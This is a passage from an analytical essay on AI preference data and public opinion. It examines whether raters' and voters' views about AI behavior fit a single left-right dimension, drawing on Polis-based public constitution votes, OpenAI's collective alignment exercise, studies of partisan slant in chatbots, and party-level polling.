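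This can be a problem even if the two qualities do not vary together perfectly. If they vary by equal amounts and their correlation across pairs is ρ, the difference between them accounts for (1 − ρ)/2 of the variation. That share is one half when the qualities are uncorrelated and 5 percent when the correlation is 0.9. At 0.9, the developer would need many more ratings to notice the second dimension.

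In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used language models to identify and score important qualities of moral dilemmas, films, wines and AI responses. They measured how independent the qualities were, on a scale where 1 means that a quality cannot be predicted from the others. The averages were between 0.835 and 0.902 for dilemmas, films and wines, but 0.540 for AI responses. Qualities of AI responses such as conciseness, clarity and depth therefore overlap considerably, at least as language models score them.

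The 15 qualities Wojtowicz and colleagues identified in AI responses also accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation between responses, compared with 15 to 17 percent for the other subjects. Raters may be reacting to differences the list omits. The calculation used no human ratings of AI responses, so these figures describe the responses, not people's disagreements about them.

In the pairs of short stories, for example, the sentences by OpenAI's GPT-5 were on average 6.5 words shorter than those by its older model GPT-4o, and readers tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences. Their slight preference for GPT-5 may therefore partly reflect its style. Comparing whole stories cannot separate the effect of style from the effects of other differences between the models.

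Developers may also show raters too narrow a range of responses. Ali and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that 21 leading language models varied much less in their preferences than people in five countries did. If all the available models give similarly cautious answers, raters who want a more direct one cannot choose it, so their preference would be missing from the data even though nobody had told them to conceal it.

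Qualities such as caution and coldness may already go together within each response, so pairing responses at random does not separate them. A developer can edit one response into four versions that are cautious and cold, cautious and warm, direct and cold, and direct and warm, while keeping the facts and length the same. If raters compare all four, caution and coldness vary independently, and predictions of held-out comparisons can show whether people's tastes in the two are separate. This works only for qualities the developer thought to vary, so it is best to include a broad sample of ordinary responses too.

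## Public votes on rules for AI behavior

Public votes on rules for AI behavior are the closest equivalent in AI to roll calls without parties or bundled bills. Unlike someone rating complete responses, a person voting on a rule such as "The AI should admit to flaws" doesn't have to weigh tone against length, and no party leader tells them how to vote.

### A constitution from public votes

The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing list, but in 2023 the company and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked the American public for another one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

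They recruited 1,002 adults to represent the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because many participants in a pilot without this filter were confused. The filter may also have removed some disagreements between people who follow AI and people who don't.

Participants used Polis, open-source software that shows one statement at a time and lets people agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, although their totals work out to about 38.

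Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. To choose rules, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other that agreed, a score they call group-aware consensus. A statement with the support of 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other scores 0.72, just below the effective cutoff of 0.723. Group size doesn't affect the score, so a small group can keep a popular statement out.

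The median score was 0.70. The statements that passed, which the researchers merged into 75 principles, included calls for honesty, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. "AI should have emotion" failed for lack of support. So did two conflicting statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and one putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues concluded that participants mostly agreed about how chatbots should behave, and that public participation might transcend partisan divides.

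### How Polis draws its map

Polis records each participant's votes as a list of numbers, with opposite values for agree and disagree. With 275 statements, each participant is a point in a 275-dimensional space. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, explains that Polis reduces this space to two dimensions to display it as a map on a screen. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which participants' votes vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation.

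A two-axis map can be drawn from nearly any table of votes, even if people voted at random, so the two axes don't show that opinion has two dimensions. If opinion has only one, the second axis shows mostly chance, while a map of opinion with ten dimensions omits eight of them.

Polis then groups people who are close together on the map. Its method, k-means clustering, starts with a center for each group and assigns every participant to the nearest center. It then moves each center to the average position of its members and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. If eight people are at positions 1 to 8 on a line, k-means can divide them into 1–4 and 5–8, although the gap between 4 and 5 is no wider than any other. The groups are therefore not evidence of polarization.

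Polis sorts participants into two to five groups, so it cannot report just one. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations on many subjects. Of the 114 with a reported number of groups, 85 had two. Anthropic's exercise also had two, which may mean only that Polis could not report fewer. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese vote on AI regulation in which Polis sorted 104 online participants into five groups, the maximum, but this does not show that they were more divided than the Americans in Anthropic's exercise.

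The number of groups also depends on whether the software builds on earlier results. Polis updates the map as votes arrive, starting each update from the previous result. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes without this history, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more accurate. But the number of groups can affect which rules win. Two groups that each agree with a statement at a rate of 90 percent give it a consensus score of 0.81, while four such groups give it 0.66.

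The vote totals released from Anthropic's exercise suggest that its two groups did not hold opposing views. On "The AI shouldn't be censored at all", 391 people agreed, 483 disagreed and 106 passed. About 41 percent of one group and 39 percent of the other agreed, so a person's group would hardly help predict their vote. The groups were also close on putting the common good above individual rights, with 57 and 62 percent in favor. Polis formed the groups from the votes, so they must differ on some statements, but they differed little on these contested ones.

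The votes are public, but nobody appears to have published a held-out test of whether a second dimension helps predict them. Gelauff counted the groups again but did not count the dimensions.

Counting the components in a map of opinions doesn't show how many real dimensions it has. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) applied principal component analysis to a survey of the opinions and demographics of researchers who work on language software. It took 34 components to account for 80 percent of the variation, and the largest, which concerned whether the field should prioritize large-scale models, accounted for only 11.7 percent. The paper reasonably warns against reducing these opinions to a few camps. But the 34 components include chance and personal quirks as well as shared disagreements. If the survey's 101 variables had been unrelated and equally varied, it would have taken 81 components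 to reach 80 percent. The researchers' opinions therefore had some common structure, but without a test on held-out answers, the number of real dimensions is unknown.

### Who chooses the statements

People who organize a public vote have some of the agenda control that party leaders have in the House, though they use it for different purposes. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a suitable rule looked like, and labeled eight of them potentially controversial. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 post about the project, reports that the Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements. The organization removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements, and proposals that were technically infeasible or were about product features instead of values, which left 275 statements.

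Huang and colleagues think the seed statements probably made little difference to the final constitution, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them. The seeds matter more for counting dimensions. In the released totals, they received about 8,100 votes, roughly a fifth of all votes cast, although they made up less than 8 percent of the remaining statements. Four of them, on marginalized communities, historical injustices, the common good and conspiracy theories, drew more than 750 votes each. Statements with this many votes provide some of the best data for finding a dimension, and several of these touch on disputes between the American parties. If scaling found a left-right dimension in these votes, it would partly reflect the organizers' choice of seed statements.

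Organizers had a similar influence on other Polis conversations. Gelauff found that 29.4 percent of votes on organizers' opening statements were disagreements, compared with 17.0 percent of votes on participants' statements. Organizers therefore seem to add more disagreement than they suppress.

Moderation could still hide divisions, so Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements with others from the same conversations that had received the same number of votes. Agreement with the rejected statements was 9.3 percentage points lower, mostly because more people had passed, and disagreement was not significantly higher. Moderators may therefore have removed mainly statements that people found unclear or irrelevant. However, the comparison covers only statements that at least ten people other than the author had voted on, so it cannot show whether statements rejected before anyone saw them would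 have divided people.

Removing duplicates creates a different problem, because scaling can find a dimension only from several related statements. Anthropic's exercise kept ten overlapping statements about objectivity and bias, but both groups supported them, so the votes on them show little about who disagrees with whom.

Polis also controls the agenda through the order in which it shows statements. Under the rule it used from 2018 to early 2025, a statement's priority rises with the square of

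(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

After ten votes, this fraction is 11/12 for a statement that everyone supports and 1/12 for one that everyone opposes. Other things being equal, the first therefore has 121 times the priority of the second, and 3.4 times the priority of one that splits voters evenly. Polis partly compensates by raising the priority of statements that separate people on its map. But the map has only two dimensions, so a statement that divides people along a third gets little of this increase. Polis may therefore collect fewer votes on the disagreements that its map leaves out. The rule may have worked differently in Anthropic's exercise, which used a modified version of Polis.

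### When nearly everyone agrees

Consensus leaves little evidence from which to count dimensions. Huang and colleagues measured division with an index:

polarization = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

The index is 0 if everyone takes the same side and 1 if the sides are equal. The median was 0.25. If nobody passes, an index of 0.25 means a split of 87.5 to 12.5 percent, so always guessing the majority side would be right 87.5 percent of the time.

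At that rate, a participant who cast 38 votes would be in the minority about five times. If Polis had chosen each person's 38 statements at random from the 275, two participants would have had about five in common. If their minority votes were unrelated, both would have been in the minority on the same statement in about one pair in twelve. The exercise had many such pairs, so a strong dimension could still show up, particularly in the heavily rated seed statements, but a weak one would be easy to miss. A researcher could set aside the lopsided statements, but the result would describe a small set of disputes, many of which the organizers had introduced.

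The high level of agreement may also come from the way people vote on Polis. In Gelauff's collection, 81.7 percent of statements drew more agreement than disagreement, and most of the conversations were not about AI. Participants can agree that an AI should be kind without giving anything up. In Anthropic's exercise, 59 percent of those who voted on a statement favoring the common good agreed with it, and 57 percent of those who voted on a conflicting statement favoring individual liberty agreed with that one. Different sets of people voted on the two, but the majorities for both suggest that many participants endorsed attractive ideas without choosing between them.

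Suppose all participants agree that an AI should be honest and that it should be kind, but half care twice as much about honesty as about kindness, and the other half the reverse. They would all vote for both rules, but they would split evenly if they had to choose between a blunt, accurate response and a gentle, evasive one. Voting on each question separately can therefore hide a dimension of disagreement, just as bundling can.

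Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people to make trade-offs between principles and left conflicts between them to the AI model. If nine in ten people support a rule, almost any way of pooling the votes would adopt it, so a designer can usually ignore the number of dimensions. The number matters when two popular rules conflict, and votes of this kind give the designer little help with those conflicts.

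### Choosing between contested responses

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to choose between AI responses instead of voting on general rules. It then compared their views with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the best behavior was debatable. For every prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices. They also scored criteria for judging the responses and wrote some of their own. OpenAI had generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions about how to answer, so it built disagreement into the exercise.

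An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of them into proposals to clarify the document or change its principles, but participants never voted on the final proposals. The company adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its staff also considered risks that the rankings could not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation.

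The 80 percent figure measures participants' agreement with the Model Spec, not with each other. If all of them had wanted more graphic content than the document allows, they would have disagreed with it but not among themselves. OpenAI left disagreement among participants for future research.

People may also have disagreed with one another in all three areas. One general preference for fewer restrictions could explain this, or each area could have its own dimension. To find out, a researcher would check whether people who want fewer limits on sexual content also want fewer limits on political content. Someone who reviewed only five prompts provides too little information to check this. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, but all six concern the same request. Also, if the responses run from restrictive to permissive on every prompt, people's rankings could fit one dimension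 even if their opinions about tone or detail differ in other ways.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that pairs contested prompts with criteria for judging the responses. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that the researchers had not used to derive the criteria. This is evidence that the criteria capture something people care about, but not that people differ in how much they care about each one. Researchers could test for such differences by estimating separate weights on the criteria for each person, as in the reward models that allow for individual raters.

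## Political slant and partisan opinion on AI

In these public votes, nobody told participants which side their party was on, and the parties had no position on most of the questions. A defender of the single dimension can accept this but reply that it is only an early stage. American parties have repeatedly drawn new issues into the left-right divide, and they could do the same with AI.

### How an issue joins the left-right divide

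The process has four steps:

1. A new question comes up. Most people have no detailed view of it, and those who do belong to both parties.
2. Prominent politicians in the two parties take opposite positions, perhaps to please activists or to win voters from the other side.
3. People who follow politics learn which position goes with their party, and many adopt it. Some with firm opinions keep them and eventually change parties.
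4. Answers to the new question now correlate with answers to older ones, so scaling places it on the existing dimension.

Suppose each party has 100 supporters who divide evenly over whether AI systems should discuss elections. Knowing a person's party doesn't help predict their view. The two parties' leaders then take opposite sides. In each party, 60 supporters follow their leaders and the other 40 stay evenly divided. One party now has 80 supporters in favor and the other has 20, so a guess based on party is right 80 percent of the time.

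Civil rights followed this course. The issue had split the Democrats and required a second dimension. In 1964 a Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson, signed the Civil Rights Act, and his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, voted against it. Many conservative white Southerners later moved to the Republican Party, and civil rights came to divide the parties. Abortion had supporters and opponents in both parties in the early 1970s, but by 1980 the party platforms took opposing positions, and voters gradually followed.

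This reply does not depend on whips, agenda control or bundled bills. People can follow party leaders who have no power over them, and those without settled opinions may be the easiest to lead. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies Philip Converse's doubts about survey answers to people who rate AI responses. It argues that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but may construct a preference on the spot when a judgment is ambiguous or involves values. If a party has a position on the issue, a rater with no settled view could use it as a shortcut.

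New issues can also take a long time to align with the left-right dimension. Ringenberg's study of the House found that votes on abortion still departed from it between 1991 and 2002, long after the party platforms had split. Each issue aligned only after party leaders divided over it. The argument that new issues eventually align therefore applies to disputes about AI only where leaders have given their supporters clear and opposing cues.

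### Cues from party leaders

The clearest cue so far concerns political bias. In July 2025 the White House required government contractors to provide "ideologically neutral" AI, according to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has called his target "woke AI". The political scientist Andrew Hall points out in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias.

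The cues on regulation are less clear. Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, avoided taking a position on this in December 2025. World Journal's *選民對處理AI議題信任度 共和黨領先民主黨*, a Chinese-language article on a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, says that Trump is pushing hard for AI development while other Republicans hold more nuanced views, and that Democrats agree the issue is urgent but have no common plan. Voters in the poll trusted the two parties on AI about equally, 42 percent to 40.

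Party supporters may also be reluctant to follow their leaders on AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Roughly three in ten in each party said neither was.

A clear cue can still change how people respond to an AI system. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers warned Republicans that AI models learned from large amounts of left-leaning material, and warned Democrats about right-leaning material from cable news and X. The study reports that perceived bias made the chatbot less persuasive. Since the researchers could write a plausible warning for either party, politicians probably could too.

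People also choose between AI systems partly by ideology. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8 percent of liberals chose a left-leaning chatbot and 64.2 percent of conservatives chose a right-leaning one. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, some openly conservative chatbots already exist. If users sort themselves this way, each developer would collect ratings from a politically narrower group. The left-right dimension could then weaken in each developer's data even as the public as a whole became more divided, just as scaling one party's senators separately removes the gap between parties.

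### Where partisans see slant

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall tested how people perceive the politics of AI answers. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that they put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies, on subjects including transgender rights, school vouchers and the death penalty. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 evaluations without knowing which model had written each answer. Grimmer told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that the researchers asked which of two answers was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then in which direction.

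On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, and Republicans saw the slant as stronger. For example, one Alibaba model argued that the United States should abolish the death penalty because human life is always valuable, and raters placed this answer on the left. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

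Hall and his coauthors repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw the most left-wing slant, but Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models Hall reports on. The lab had published the first results in May 2025, before the White House order, so the order cannot have created the perception, though earlier complaints about biased AI may have contributed.

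These results are not evidence of a single dimension. Scaling finds dimensions in disagreements, and if Republicans and Democrats both say that an answer leans left, they agree about it. Here they disagree mainly about how strong the slant is. The researchers also could not have found other dimensions with this design, because all the questions were political and they asked respondents only about political bias.

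One of Hall's findings also fits poorly with the spatial model behind roll-call scaling. In that model, conservatives prefer a conservative answer to a neutral one because it is closer to their own position. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers that favored their own side more highly than the other party did, but both groups, and independents, gave much higher quality ratings to answers without a slant. If the same people judged both slant and quality, some of this preference may be illusory, since a person who finds an answer poor for another reason may also call it biased.

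### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues asked people whether they approved of AI answers instead of asking only which way the answers leaned. They chose 20 divisive issues, took ten questions on each from Reddit posts, and generated eight answers to each question. Five were ordinary answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT also wrote one answer for each side of the issue and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side.

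Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The researchers converted the ratings into an approval score from 0 to 1. The table shows average scores for some of the answers, grouped by the participants' side of the issue.

| Answer | Participants on the conservative side | Participants on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
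| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The one-sided answers support the claim that ideology organizes judgments of AI. Participants' political side strongly affected their approval of these answers, while age, sex, ethnicity and employment hardly mattered. On political questions, then, political position can predict ratings far better than demographic categories do.

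How much the two sides disagree about AI answers depends on which answers they are rating. They disagreed about the issues as much as before, but their average approval of the balanced answers differed by only 0.01. In the roll-call formula, the slope β would be large for the one-sided answers and close to zero for most of the balanced ones. A developer that trained a model to give balanced answers and then collected ratings of them might find little left-right disagreement, even though the raters' politics had not changed.

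An average can also hide disagreements that cancel out. Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's ordinary answers almost equally overall, but the answers appealed more to liberals on abortion and more to conservatives on deportation. Balanced answers did not satisfy everyone. Conservatives' approval on abortion fell by 26 percent when GPT gave a balanced answer instead of a conservative one, and one participant complained that school vouchers did not have two sides.

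Stray and colleagues applied principal component analysis to participants' positions to see whether the issues fit one dimension. The largest component ran from liberal to conservative, but the second accounted for almost as much variation. Opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were closer to the second component than to the first. Most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers.

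The second component is weaker evidence than it appears. Each person answered only four of the 20 questions, so 80 percent of the table was empty, and the researchers did not test whether a second component improved predictions of hidden answers. Once the researchers had lined up the liberal and conservative sides, every pair of issues was positively correlated, as a single main dimension with low constraint would produce. The analysis also covers only opinions about policy, so it does not show how many dimensions people's ratings of AI answers have.

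The study removed some of the things people might have disagreed about in those ratings. The researchers limited answers to 150 words and stripped out formatting to separate approval of the politics from approval of the style. This was a sensible way to study political neutrality, but it gave raters who dislike long answers little chance to show it.

Participants rated each answer on seven statements, such as whether it was fair and whether they could trust the AI, and the seven ratings correlated strongly. Stray and colleagues reasonably conclude that the statements measure much the same thing. This does not mean that raters differ along one dimension. If one person prefers short answers and another prefers long ones, each may find the answers they prefer both fairer and more trustworthy, and each person's seven ratings would still rise and fall together.

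### Party and opinion on AI

Surveys can show whether party already predicts people's opinions about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party's supporters who felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% |
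| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% |

The partisan gap in concern about AI has grown since 2025, but it is still only half as large as in 2021, when Republicans were more worried. The recent change came mainly from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2026, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14 percentage points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed.

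Cue-taking would produce roughly this pattern, since people at the ideological ends tend to follow politics closely and a Republican president was promoting AI. But the survey does not show what caused the change. Supporters of the party in power may also worry less because they trust the government to manage AI. The Washington Times (2026), citing Pew data, reports that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the country to regulate AI well. That difference may reflect opinions of the president as much as of AI.

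The reversal is also evidence against the view that ideology alone determines where a new issue falls on the left-right scale. A researcher scaling these opinions would have placed worry about AI on the right in 2021 and on the left in 2026. Party leaders may be able to draw AI into the left-right divide, but a designer cannot tell in advance which side each opinion will end up on.

How well party predicts people's answers also varies greatly by question. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 asked about several risks, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. The next table uses four questions from that poll and two from Pew. It shows how many errors someone would make in guessing the answers of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, first without knowing anyone's party and then knowing it.

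| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Errors without party | Errors with party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will probably lead to fewer jobs | 75% | 68% | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 47.5 | 46.5 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 45 | 42 |
| High risk of increasing economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 49 | 35 |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 38.5 | 38.5 |
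| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 32 | 32 |

Knowing a person's party substantially improves predictions of their answer only on inequality, where it eliminates 14 of 49 errors. It doesn't help at all on extinction, despite a gap of 16 percentage points between the parties, because most people in both parties give the same answer.

The partisan gap over inequality may be recent. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll in which more than four in ten of both Democrats and Republicans expected AI to widen the income gap. However, the question in that poll was whether the income gap would increase or decrease over five years, while the question in the later poll was how high the risk was, so the two do not measure a trend.

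The AP-NORC poll from September 2026 found a similar mixture. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment. But the two priorities for government with the most support were keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Most people in both parties supported them, with little difference between the parties.

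### From a party gap to a single dimension

A party gap on one question says little about whether one dimension organizes answers to many. Suppose that on each of two questions, 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans agree, and that nothing except party connects a person's two answers. If the parties are equally large, the correlation between the answers is the product of the two gaps:

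0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

This is too small to help much in predicting one answer from the other. With gaps of 60 points, as in the earlier example of 80 percent against 20, the correlation would be 0.36. Party must divide people very sharply on both questions before their answers to the two are closely correlated. The actual correlation could be higher if ideology also connects people's answers within each party, but we can't tell whether it does from the party gaps alone.

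A single dimension leaves much of the variation in voters' opinions unexplained, even on issues that the parties have contested for decades. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) analyzed how US voters answered 46 questions on subjects including abortion, guns, immigration and health care. One component accounted for 32 percent of the variation. This is more than Lauderdale and colleagues found in Broockman's survey, perhaps because the 46 questions included several on the same subjects. Opinions about AI could become as partisan as opinions on these issues and still depend mostly on factors outside that single dimension.

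People's opinions about regulation also may not predict how they judge a chatbot's response. Someone may want strict rules for AI companies but prefer a chatbot that refuses almost nothing. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) addresses AI behavior more directly, with a survey of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about what developers should adjust in their systems' output.

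People in the United States and Germany gave the most support to making AI output accurate and safe. They were more cautious about correcting bias and about having AI portray society as it ought to be instead of as it is. Ideology affected support for portraying an ideal society more in the United States than in Germany. The survey therefore covers some goals that most people share and others that may divide people politically. It measured support for each goal separately, so it does not show which people would give up some accuracy for safety, or how they would judge a particular answer.

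### When a few political disputes matter most

A defender of a single dimension could also reply that disagreements about length or warmth, though perhaps common, seldom need a collective decision, because each user can choose a setting. But a company has to decide how its system will handle abortion, elections or gender by default, and these are the subjects on which the parties have positions. In OpenAI's exercise, too, disagreement with the company's rules was concentrated in a few areas, including political content. If these disputes are the ones that matter, one dimension may be enough for the decisions a designer has to make, even if it explains little of what people like or dislike about ordinary responses.

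Measuring where raters stand from left to right makes sense for a system limited to partisan questions if its designer wants answers that both parties will accept. The White House order concerned political neutrality, and AI companies have responded by adjusting their models to perform well on tests of it.

But restricting the system to political disputes does not make them all divide people along the same line. Stray and colleagues worked only on divisive political issues and still defined the two sides separately for each one. That approach lets a person be on the liberal side of an abortion question and the conservative side of a death penalty question. It also avoids assuming a number of dimensions, but a designer must then learn where people stand on every issue that comes up.

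The important disputes over AI behavior may not be partisan. People in both parties want humans to stay in control of AI, but they could disagree about when AI should refuse an instruction or act without asking permission. Politicians might eventually turn those disagreements into party positions. Until they do, a system that looks only for agreement between left and right could miss the people on the losing side of these disputes.

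A direct test would have the same people rate answers to political and nonpolitical prompts. Researchers could estimate each person's left-right position from separate policy questions, then check how much it improves predictions of hidden ratings for both kinds of prompt. None of the experiments on political slant did this. Stray and colleagues explain that two existing collections of ratings would not have suited their study because Community Alignment has no political prompts and PRISM has neither shared prompts nor a record of participants' positions on the issues. If researchers repeated the test after party leaders took up a new question about AI, they could also see whether raters followed those leaders.
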